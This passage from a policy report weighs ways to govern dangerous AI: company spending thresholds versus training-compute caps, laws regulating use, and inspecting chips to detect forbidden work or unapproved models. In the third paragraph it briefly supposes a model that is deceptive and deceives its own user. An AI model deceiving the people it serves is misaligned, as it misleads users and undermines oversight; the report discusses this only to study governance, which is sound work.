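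Both versions cover only the leading companies. At current prices, $1 billion would rent enough compute for about 50,000 training runs of 10^22 FLOP. If a single run of that size could produce a dangerous model, nearly everyone able to carry it out would be spending far too little to meet the spending test. Company-based rules can therefore replace a trigger meant to give early warning of new abilities, but they can't replace a cap on training compute.

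### Controlling what people do with models

Governments could regulate the use of AI instead of trying to prevent training. Laws on use can cover particular decisions or harms, whatever the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such laws can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because so many people use AI. They argue that under a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

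They also point out that some dangers arise during training. A user can't be expected to notice that a model is deceptive, and may be the one it deceives. And a law on use can punish people for a catastrophe only after it has happened. Scher and colleagues don't think better defences would make up for this, because attackers may act first even where defenders eventually have the advantage.

A stricter approach is to control the chips that run models. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or allow chips to run only approved models. AI companies already check their own services for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it's unclear how thorough those checks are. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is misusing an existing one. If inspectors couldn't tell whether chips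 were doing forbidden work, the chips would have to be switched off.

This approach also fails sooner than a training cap, because many computers that couldn't train a dangerous model could still run one. It works better if a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons at great length or when thousands of copies work together. Barnett notes that dangerous use might then require large clusters, which inspectors could already be monitoring under a training cap.
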